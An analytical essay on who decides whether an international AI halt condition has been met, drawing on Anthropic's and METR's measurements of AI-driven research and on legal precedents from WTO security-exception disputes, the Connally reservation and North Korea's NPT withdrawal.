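# When each state judges for itself: national determinations and unilateral enforcement of AI halt conditions

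## Who decides when there is no judge

A halt condition is a specified event in artificial intelligence (AI), such as a system reaching a certain level of capability, that should stop or limit further development. Many proposals for governing the most advanced AI systems include one, under which developers or governments carry on but agree in advance to stop if a particular danger sign appears. Someone must then determine whether the sign has appeared. Within a country, a regulator or court can make that determination. Between countries, usually no body has the authority to make it, so each government decides for itself and may act on its decision by leaving the agreement, restricting trade, or sabotaging or attacking a rival's project.

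The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to prepare for a halt of this kind. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) define a Halt as a global moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until the field is justifiably confident that work can resume without catastrophe. They use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt on demand. Having that machinery would not settle who decides when to use it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has also argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as The Decoder reported.

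### Finding that a condition has come true

Companies already set halt conditions for themselves. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form, which is that if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. Its example of X, a "tripwire capability", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Part of the appeal is that people can accept the same commitment whether they expect such a model next year or never.

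The direct way to test a model for this ability would be to give untrained volunteers the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky goes through the substitutes, from the most realistic to the most practical: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and plain questions about chemistry and biology. Most testing in 2024 used such questions. A model that does badly on easy ones is very likely far from the tripwire, but if it does well, the tester has to infer whether it is near.

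Test scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do better with more skilful prompting or with tools, or it may have scored well only because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest that the capability is near. Somebody must also decide how near it has to be.

### What counts as "most"

Suppose two governments agree to stop all frontier training once AI does "most" of any laboratory's research. The worry is that AI systems would by then be designing their own successors, perhaps faster than people could check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, seems directly relevant to this condition. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

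The government of the country where the laboratory sits can point out that 26% is well short of half, and that Anthropic found no measured work that Claude did with full autonomy. A rival government can use the same index to reach the opposite answer. The index grades work from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, and over 90% of the work stood at "AI collaborates" or higher, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. A model that designs an experiment together with a researcher has done research in an ordinary sense of the word, and on that reading the condition was met some time ago.

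The 26% figure also depends on judgments. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A suspicious government would object that the developer's own model had graded the developer's work. It might also want to weight tasks by their importance to the next model, which could raise or lower the figure.

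A third reading of "most" concerns AI's share of the resulting progress instead of its share of the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, tried to estimate this in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably caused the majority of the increase. If progress runs at *r* times its old rate, and AI accounts for a fraction *s* of the increase, then AI accounts for *s*(*r* − 1)/*r* of all current progress. If AI caused the whole increase (*s* = 1), its share is 23% at the bottom of METR's range, exactly half at the central estimate and 67% at the top. So even a government that adopts METR's estimate can answer either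 yes or no.

The two governments could also disagree about whether a forecast is enough to justify a halt. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's index in which Claude leads the company's internal research by the middle of 2027. A government that needs months to organise a response could argue, on the same logic as Karnofsky's buffer, that waiting for 51% means acting too late. The other could reply that the text it signed covers what AI does, not what it is forecast to do. Both could be sincere, but each also has an obvious interest in the reading it prefers, since a halt takes away the leader's advantage. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a government believes its reading or just benefits from it.

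Better access to the facts would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Anthropic has a real threshold of this type in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test as having two parts. The company must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By early November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already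 crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Even people with direct access to the evidence have been unsure what it showed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. METR and Anthropic were cooperating and looking at the same data, advantages that two rival governments would probably lack.

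People can also adjust a threshold to suit their wishes after it has been crossed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a laboratory's line but seems harmless, the laboratory will change the line or find some way to ignore the event. There seems little reason to expect more discipline from governments, which have more at stake.

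Drafters can reduce the room for dispute by basing halt conditions on cruder facts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they need a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They note that counting everything an AI company does would achieve this, but the cap would then also apply to safety research and to giving outsiders access to models. They propose a narrower definition, accepting fuzzy boundaries and erring on the side of counting too much. A halt condition based on computing power would likewise be easier to apply than one that uses the word "most", but it would stop some work that nobody fears. Somebody would also still have to find out how much computing power the other side had used.

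### Auto-interpretation

In domestic law, a dispute over "most" would go to a judge. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, can hear a case only if both states have consented. Under its Statute, states can declare in advance that they accept its jurisdiction, but fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has one.

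The lawyer Leo Gross called this situation "autointerpretation". In *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*, Gross (1953) argued that where no authority can declare what the law is and how it applies, and the states in dispute cannot agree, each has a right to interpret the law for itself. People tend to forget the limit he placed on this right, which is that a state's interpretation is not a decision, so it is not final and does not bind anyone else.

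In the example, the rival government may conclude that AI now does most of Anthropic's research and set its own policy on that basis. The host government may deny this, and neither government has a legal duty to accept the other's view. The matter stays legally open until the two agree, one concedes, or they submit it to a tribunal.

Guggenheim (1953) argues in *What Is Positive International Law?* that there are no legal "facts in themselves", and that some organ, following some procedure, establishes every fact that has legal consequences. On this view, whether a halt condition has been met depends on an organ's finding and not only on what happened. That fits halt conditions rather well, but two states in a dispute are separate organs with their own findings, and they have no last organ whose finding stands, as a national court system does.

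Where an international body exists, judges have tried to keep the parties out of the decision. Guggenheim recalls the Mosul dispute of 1925, when the Council of the League of Nations had to allot a territory to Turkey or Iraq. The League's court advised that the disputants' votes should not count, since nobody can be judge in his own case. That advice was useful because other Council members could vote. Without such a body, each party judges its own case, and the law has to manage the consequences another way.

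### Acting on a reading that may be wrong

It manages them mainly by putting the risk of error on the state that acts. International law lets a state answer a breach with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make the other state stop the breach. In the leading case, from 1978, Pan American wanted to fly from the American West Coast to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. France held that its 1946 air services agreement with the United States did not allow the change, and on 3 May French police surrounded a Pan American plane at Orly airport and kept the passengers on board. The United States responded with an order that would have stopped Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles from July. The two governments agreed to arbitrate just before the order was due to take effect.

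In the *Air Services* award of December 1978, the tribunal sided with the United States on the change of aircraft. It also held that the United States did not have to wait for a ruling before responding. The tribunal said that, unless a treaty provides otherwise, each state "establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States" and may respond to what it sees as a breach with countermeasures that stay within the limits on armed force and are roughly proportionate to the breach.

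The other half of the rule comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts codes of international law. In its commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the Commission wrote that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the assessment is wrong, the state has itself broken the law, even if it honestly believed it was right. So if the rival government breaks a trade agreement to punish a laboratory that kept training, and a tribunal later finds that 26% was not "most", the rival was breaking the law from the first day. Because countermeasures exclude force, they also cannot justify the more violent versions of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project.

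The rule seems fair, but it has effect only if a tribunal hears the case in time to matter. *Air Services* took about seven months from the incident at Orly to the award, which is quick for a dispute between states, but Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

### When the state's opinion is the test

Everything so far assumes that a state can be wrong about whether a condition has been met. A self-judging clause removes that assumption by making the state's own opinion the test, and it is easy to confuse with the mere lack of a court. If the imagined agreement says training must stop "when AI does most of a laboratory's research", each government reads the condition for itself, but the test is still what AI does, and a government that misreads it is in breach. If the agreement instead says "when a party considers that AI does most of a laboratory's research", a government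 that sincerely holds that opinion has satisfied the clause, even if every expert disagrees. The security exception in world trade law and the withdrawal clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both use this kind of wording.

A treaty might instead keep the first wording and bar any court from hearing disputes about it. If a government continues training after the condition is met, it is still in breach, and other states may still say so and respond, but they cannot get a court judgment.

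The best-known self-judging text combined the two devices, which may be why people confuse them. In 1946 the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the ICJ except for matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally of Texas had added the last eight words, so lawyers call this the Connally reservation. It let the United States decide whether a matter was domestic, and therefore whether the Court could hear the case, but it did not change what the United States owed other countries under its treaties.

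France had a similar reservation, and in the *Norwegian Loans* case it worked against France. France sued Norway on behalf of French bondholders who wanted payment at gold value. Because a state can invoke its opponent's reservation, Norway used the French one to declare the bonds a domestic matter. In July 1957 the Court held, by twelve votes to three, that it had no jurisdiction. It did not examine whether such a reservation was valid, because neither government had raised the point.

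Judge Hersch Lauterpacht voted with the majority but thought the Court should have asked whether the French reservation was valid. Under the Statute, the Court itself settles disputes about its jurisdiction, and the reservation gave that power to France. His deeper objection came from contract law, under which there is no debt if the debtor decides whether and how far it exists. He considered an acceptance on such terms merely "a declaration of a political principle and purpose". Norway had suggested that a court could disregard a plainly abusive use of the reservation, but Lauterpacht did not think the wording allowed this.

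Lauterpacht's objection also applies to a halt agreement if the government that hosts the laboratory, and so owes the halt, judges for itself whether the conditions for a halt have been met. That government has then promised very little. Drafters could instead let the rival government decide, but the host would then have promised to stop whenever a competitor said so. A government with a leading AI industry seems very unlikely to accept that unless it got the same power in return.

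The usual reply to Lauterpacht is that states would not sign at all without an escape clause, and that a promise with one is better than none. This has some merit, because a government that has signed must at least state its opinion openly and defend it, and a political declaration can change behaviour even if no court will enforce it. But the American record does not prove that states would refuse to sign without such a clause. The Senate approved the 1946 declaration by 60 votes to 2 with Connally's words in it, and nobody knows how it would have voted without them.

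Every other state could also use the words against the United States, a drawback their supporters seem to have underrated. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board in 1955, the United States sued it at the Court. Bulgaria invoked the Connally reservation and claimed the matter was domestic, and the United States dropped the case in 1960. France had given up its own similar reservation the year before.

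## The security exception in world trade law

Trade tribunals have had to decide how much a self-judging clause leaves to the state that invokes it, a question the International Court did not have to answer in *Norwegian Loans*. The treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO) allow a government to break its trade commitments to protect its security. Since 2019 several WTO panels, the small tribunals that hear disputes between members, have ruled on how far a government's own opinion settles whether it may do so. The United States says the panels should not have ruled on this question. The outcome of China's complaint about American limits on exports of advanced chips, which AI developers need to train their models, would probably depend on the same clause.

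### How far "it considers" reaches

The security exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and became part of WTO law in 1995. Paragraph (b) protects "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", where "it" means the government that acts. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

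The grammar leaves unclear how much of the article "it considers" covers. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first ruling on the article, the panel set out three possibilities. The government might judge only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or everything, including whether a war or emergency exists. Under the third reading, a tribunal would have nothing left to examine.

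American officials wrote the text in Geneva in July 1947, for the charter of an International Trade Organization that never came into being. They argued over how much each country should be able to judge for itself, according to Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's minutes, which the WTO panel used. The War Department's representative wanted each country to have the power to interpret the exception independently. Others expected some countries to abuse such a power, and one said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter". The delegation considered wording under which a country would judge both whether its action was necessary and whether it related to a listed subject. After a vote, it proposed wording that let the country judge only whether its action was necessary.

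Three weeks later the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency" was, and whether the Netherlands could claim one to protect its farmers on the grounds that some peace treaties were still unsigned. The American delegate replied that the drafters had wanted to avoid an exception that would permit "anything under the sun", and had in mind the years 1939 to 1941, when the United States controlled its trade tightly before joining the war. The Australian delegate then asked whether a country hurt by a security measure could still complain. The American delegate said it could seek some form of redress, but could not claim that the measure violated the charter.

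The United States still relies on that last answer. It is more ambiguous than it looks, because the American spoke of action "not in conflict with the terms" of the exception, which suggests that other action might conflict with them.

### Four decades of restraint

Governments rarely tested the clause in its first decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and lost by 17 votes to 1 after the British delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security. Two years later Congress restricted imports of cheese and other dairy products, citing an "existing emergency in international relations". The American government admitted the breach rather than defend the law, and GATT members let the Netherlands limit imports of American wheat flour in return, renewing the permission each year until 1959. In 1975 Sweden imposed quotas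 on shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. It announced the end of most of them in 1977.

The WTO panel surveyed this history and found that most governments had invoked wartime or emergency powers in response to armed conflicts and acute crises, and seldom to disguise protectionism. This is some evidence that states can restrain themselves under a loosely worded clause. But the GATT's procedures may explain part of that restraint, since before 1989 setting up a panel required consensus, and the accused government could block it. The record therefore shows little about what governments would have done if a tribunal had been easily available.

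The United States used this power over procedure in 1985. On 1 May President Reagan declared that Nicaragua's policies posed an extraordinary threat to American security and banned all trade with the country from 7 May. Nicaragua answered that a small developing country could not threaten the United States, and that the two were not at war and still had full diplomatic relations. It also argued that a government cannot rely on an emergency it created itself. GATT's *United States – Trade Measures Affecting Nicaragua* (1986) records that the United States accepted a panel only on the understanding that the panel could not examine whether the security claim was valid or why the United States had made it.

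The panel concluded that it could find the United States neither in compliance with its obligations nor in breach of them. It then considered the redress that the American delegate had mentioned in 1947, now called a non-violation claim. A country can bring one when another country's measure, even a lawful one, deprives it of benefits it reasonably expected, and it can eventually get permission to withdraw trade concessions of its own. But the embargo had already stopped trade in both directions, so Nicaragua had nothing left to withdraw. Members never adopted the report. Raghavan (1986) reported in *Nicaragua* that the panel had obliquely suggested that members agree on a formal interpretation of the article to prevent its excessive use.

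The ICJ ruled against the United States over the same embargo in June 1986. It applied a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, whose security exception covered measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests and lacked the words "it considers". The Court contrasted this wording with Article XXI, decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary, and found that it was not. Russia and Ukraine both cited the judgment in their later trade dispute. The judgment supports the view that "it considers" changes the test, but the Court mentioned Article XXI only for contrast and did not decide how many parts of the clause those words govern.

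### Russia's transit restrictions

Between 2014 and 2016 Russia restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine to Central Asia. Trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic had to detour through Belarus and carry special seals and registration cards, and Russia barred some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that the panel could not review the matter once Russia had invoked the exception. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that no tribunal could judge such a claim.

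The panel disagreed, mainly because the listed circumstances are meant to limit a government's discretion, and could not if that government alone decided whether they were present. The panel added that, on Russia's reading, a member's obligations would depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member". Lauterpacht had made much the same point about the debtor who decides whether there is a debt.

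The panel then applied a test with four parts.

1. **An emergency.** The panel decided for itself whether one existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not qualify unless they also raise military or public-order concerns.
2. **Timing.** The panel also checked for itself that Russia had acted during the emergency, which only required comparing dates.
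3. **Security interests.** A government generally defines its own, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give.
4. **A plausible connection.** The measures must not be so remote from the emergency that a security purpose is implausible.

Russia met these requirements while disclosing little. It would describe the emergency only indirectly, by putting a "hypothetical" case about unrest and refugees in a neighbouring country and pointing to a report in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this, relying also on UN General Assembly resolutions and other countries' sanctions against Russia. It considered Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". It also held that responsibility for the crisis was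 irrelevant, which rules out Nicaragua's argument about emergencies that a government creates itself.

Ukraine argued that Russia's real purpose in imposing the 2016 restrictions was to punish it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but considered the dispute over it part of the same crisis. This shows how weak the requirement of a plausible connection can be, since a government with mixed motives can meet it if one of them is a credible concern for security.

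Once Russia had passed all four parts of the test, the panel let Russia alone decide whether the restrictions were necessary. It did not compare them with the harm to Ukraine or look for a milder alternative. Bahri describes the approach as a mixture of objective and subjective review that balances a state's rights against the danger of misuse. The balance depends heavily on the emergency requirement, since a government close to war can easily meet the other requirements.

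### Governments that failed the test

Saudi Arabia nevertheless failed the plausible connection requirement in 2020. Qatar had complained that Saudi Arabia was not protecting the rights of the Qatari broadcaster beIN against a pirate service called beoutQ. The WTO's intellectual property agreement has a security exception with the same wording as Article XXI, and the panel applied the test from the Russian case to it. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's decision to cut all diplomatic and consular relations with Qatar in 2017 proved there was an emergency.

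The panel accepted the Saudi measures that had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, since they plausibly served the aim of ending all dealings with Qataris. But the Saudi authorities had also failed to bring criminal proceedings against beoutQ, and the panel could not see how prosecuting the pirates would have required any dealings with Qatar. The exception therefore did not cover that failure, because a government cannot use it to excuse conduct unrelated to the emergency, even when the emergency is real.

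The United States failed at an earlier step of the test, which requires that an emergency exist. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium after government reports found that imports threatened national security. In December 2022 panels ruled against it in four cases about these tariffs. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a commentary on the rulings, the panels held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to a war in its gravity. They considered harm to American metal producers a domestic matter. Global excess steel capacity was an international problem, but governments were discussing it in the usual forums, which the panels took as a sign that relations had not reached a crisis.

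That last step may discourage governments from negotiating about a danger before they act, because doing so could weaken their legal case. The commentary objects that the exception would then cover only governments with no other choice. It also raises the question of whether the United States might have won with an earlier and clearer argument. The United States had maintained throughout that the panel could not review its claim, and it set out parts of its case about an emergency only in its closing statement. A government that relies on denying review can be badly prepared if the judges review its claim anyway.

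In the other case it lost that month, the United States had required goods from Hong Kong to carry a "China" label after China tightened its control over the territory in 2020. The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about human rights and democracy there, but found that relations had not deteriorated far enough to count as an emergency, partly because trade and cooperation continued in many areas.

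Kim (2025) concludes that panels now confine the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. That fits the cases the United States lost fairly well, but it is stricter than the standard in the Russian case, where the panel included "heightened tension or crisis" and noted that some trade still crossed the border. How serious an emergency must be is still a matter of judgment, but panels now make that judgment rather than the government claiming the emergency.

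### The American case for self-judgment

The American argument is stronger than these defeats might suggest. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), filed in one of the steel cases, argues from the text that "nothing" in the agreement prevents "any action" that the government itself considers necessary. It adds that the interests are "its" interests, and that an outsider cannot say what a country regards as essential to its safety. The French and Spanish versions also use verb forms that suggest a belief more than a fact.

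Other rules are worded differently from Article XXI. The GATT's exceptions for public morals and health cover measures that are simply "necessary", and panels review those. The rule on non-violation complaints applies only where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that it does. When members wanted a tribunal to check a government's opinion, they wrote this into the text, and Article XXI has no such addition.

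The listed circumstances are hard to reconcile with USTR's reading, because a drafter who wanted governments to judge everything would hardly need to list them. USTR replies that the list guides a government's judgment but leaves the decision to that government. It cites the American delegate's answer to Australia in 1947 and the chairman's remark at the same meeting that the atmosphere inside the organisation would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. An injured country could still bring a non-violation claim and restore the balance by withdrawing concessions of its own.

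These arguments seem to show that members left a good deal to each government, but not that they left everything. The panel in the Russian case accepted the first point when it refused to review whether the measures were necessary. The rule about what a panel "determines" dates from 1994, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters meant in 1947. The American delegation's minutes are better evidence, and they record a vote against the reading that the United States now defends.

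The United States also makes the practical argument that a ruling will not persuade a government to drop a measure it thinks essential. Its own conduct lends this some support. In 1984 GATT members adopted a panel report against an American cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota, which the United States had not tried to justify under Article XXI. The Americans kept the cut anyway, saying that the wider dispute had to be settled first. The dairy case is a partial counterexample, because GATT members could authorise the Netherlands to retaliate. A ruling may do more to support other countries' responses than to change the losing government's conduct.

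### Appeals to an empty court

In January 2023 the United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings to the Appellate Body, which reviews panel reports. But the United States had blocked appointments to that body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Under WTO rules a panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the appeals left the rulings without legal force. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) reported that the Hong Kong case was still unresolved more than a year later and that China was calling for the appeal mechanism to be restored.

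Unlike the two governments in the earlier AI example, WTO members are subject to compulsory tribunals that can reject a government's own reading of the treaty. But a member that loses can keep its reading in place by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, which brings back something close to auto-interpretation.

The same clause matters for AI because it is at issue in DS615, China's case against American controls on advanced chips. China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, in December 2022. The Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reported that the United States agreed to consult but said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security. The United States let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). If consultations fail, China can request a panel.

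A panel might find it hard to call American relations with China an emergency, given how much the two countries trade. The United States could argue instead that the controls concern goods that supply a military establishment. That ground does not require an emergency, and the recent rulings did not have to apply it. Czechoslovakia raised the difficulty with it in 1949, when it objected that American controls were aimed at its "military potential", a term broad enough to cover almost anything in an economy. The objection applies well to advanced chips, since the same chip can be used to train a weapons system or a customer-service model. The Russian panel suggested that a measure "relating to" military supply would need a close and genuine connection with it, and that a tribunal could check this objectively. The United States would presumably answer that this too is for each government to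 decide.

The United States has since asked WTO members to write its reading of the security exception into WTO law. Its December 2025 paper, *On WTO Reform*, listed the exception among the subjects for reform. Its March 2026 paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, called for an authoritative interpretation, which is a binding decision by the members on what the article means. Each government would decide both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present. A panel would merely "note the invocation", in the wording given in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). That commentary points out that the Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024. The Biden proposal stressed non-violation claims as the remedy for injured countries, and the commentary raises the question of whether the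 Trump administration still supports them.

Such an interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members, or 125 of the current 166. The United States took the proposal to the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The meeting produced relatively little beyond a draft statement on reform and one widely supported agreement, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026). Many governments have reason to hesitate, since the interpretation would protect China's and Russia's security claims as fully as America's.

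### The same clause in an AI agreement

Suppose the two governments in the earlier example copy Article XXI(b) into their agreement to halt frontier training, keeping "war or other emergency in international relations" as the relevant circumstance. The halt condition is met, but the government that hosts the leading laboratory lets that laboratory keep training. The government invokes the exception, saying that its rival is about to overtake it in secret. Suppose also that a tribunal has jurisdiction and its rulings take effect.

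The tribunal could check whether an emergency existed, using public evidence such as broken relations, sanctions and UN resolutions. The host would struggle to prove one if the two governments were still trading and negotiating, as they probably would be under a working agreement. A sudden advance in AI might not count as an emergency until it caused a crisis between them. Drafters could avoid this problem by replacing the emergency with a different condition, such as evidence that another party has resumed prohibited training. The tribunal could then rule on that condition, but it would need intelligence reports or a laboratory's records. If the drafters had also copied paragraph (a), each government could withhold those documents. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* notes that WTO panels have not settled how this right to withhold affects the burden of proof.

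Timing would be easier to check and could matter more than it did in Russia's case. A government that resumed training in March because it expected an emergency in June would fail this test, even if its forecast proved right. That would deter false alarms but also penalise a government that acted early because it thought waiting would be too late.

The other two parts would stop only careless or cynical uses. A government can easily describe falling behind a rival in a technology with military uses as a threat to essential security, and training a more capable model is a plausible response. The tribunal could reject a tariff on the rival's cars as an implausible one. It would have much more trouble catching a government that mainly wanted to protect its laboratory's commercial lead but also had a real military worry, since Russia had mixed motives and still passed.

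The tribunal could not ask whether the training was necessary. The host would not have to show that an inspection, a warning or a shorter training run would have failed, and the test would not limit how far the host went once it qualified. This gap is tolerable in trade law because most excessive measures cost money and a government can later reverse them, but it could not easily reverse a training run that produces a dangerous system.

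The American remedy would not work in a halt agreement. An injured country in a trade dispute can withdraw concessions of similar value and leave most of the treaty in place, but the obvious concession for a rival to withdraw from a halt agreement is its own halt, and both governments would then be training again.

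## Leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A government that no longer wants to observe a halt could leave the agreement instead of invoking an exception to it. Most arms control treaties allow this, and several use much the same wording as Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal, and governments still disagree about whether it left.

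### What Article X requires

A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events.

The words "if it decides" work much like "it considers" in trade law. Other governments can doubt that a state is sincere, but they can hardly prove that it has misjudged its own supreme interests. They have more room to dispute whether the events relate to nuclear weapons. A quarrel over fishing rights would presumably not qualify, although the grammar again leaves unclear whether the state decides this too. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, evidently thought the state does not, since in April 1993 they publicly questioned whether North Korea's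 reasons met the requirement.

The duties to give three months' notice and to state reasons are the easiest to check. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which had the same test and the same three-month notice period but did not require a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council or give reasons. The NPT's drafters added both duties. According to *NPT Withdrawal*, an article on the Council's role, they wanted the Council to have a chance to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace.

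Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, therefore call the right to withdraw a qualified one. *Right to Withdraw from the NPT* adds that the UN Charter limits the right, because it lets the Security Council act against a dangerous withdrawal. But the Council's power does not make the withdrawal invalid, and any of the five permanent members can veto such action.

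### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. By early 1993 IAEA inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to visit two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing the IAEA's demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war. According to the Acronym Institute, China would not agree to strong measures, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused. On 11 June, a day before the notice was due to take effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it had suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

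Article X does not mention suspending a withdrawal, but nobody had to decide what North Korea's 1993 suspension meant for most of a decade, because a 1994 agreement with the United States froze the country's plutonium production. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reports that North Korea cited American threats and a new IAEA resolution, and denied any intention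 of producing nuclear weapons.

North Korea's argument that only one day of notice remained has some basis. The United States had joined a statement recording the suspension, and a suspended notice could be read as one that the state may resume where it stopped. But the notice period exists so that other states can respond to the events behind a withdrawal, and by 2003 the crisis described in the 1993 notice was ten years old. If North Korea was right, any state could serve 89 days of notice, suspend it, and then be able to leave on one day's notice indefinitely. This seems a strong reason to reject its reading.

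If North Korea did not leave the treaty in January, it either left in April or never left. The James Martin Center treated the January announcement as a fresh notice that would take effect on 10 April. Japan held that North Korea remained a party even after that date because it had not followed the proper procedure, according to VOA.

The Security Council could have settled the matter, at least politically. The United States and others tried to get a statement from it before 10 April, but China and Russia blocked them, according to the Acronym Institute. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, writes that China kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The resolution after the test demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and, in the next paragraph, that it return to the treaty. The demand to return implies that North Korea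 had left, though the demand to retract fits better with a state that is still inside.

The treaty's parties also avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a party. Displaying its name plate at their conferences would have implied that it was, and throwing the plate away would have meant accepting its withdrawal. According to Ford, they compromised by keeping the plate behind the chair's desk. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) listed North Korea's status among the issues for that year's review conference, and the parties still have not ruled on it. Many of them do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in breach of the treaty. North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors have not worked there since 2009.

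A ruling against North Korea might not have stopped it, but the lack of one made it easier for the Council to do nothing in the three years between the country's announcement that it was leaving and its first weapon test.

### Attempts to tighten the clause

Most proposals keep the right to withdraw but try to attach worse consequences to using it. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, wanted the Security Council to decide in advance how it would treat any state that broke the rules and then gave notice of withdrawal. The Council would presume a threat to peace, and the state's nuclear material and equipment would stay under inspection. Deciding early helps because the Council's members would not yet know whose ally the rule would hurt.

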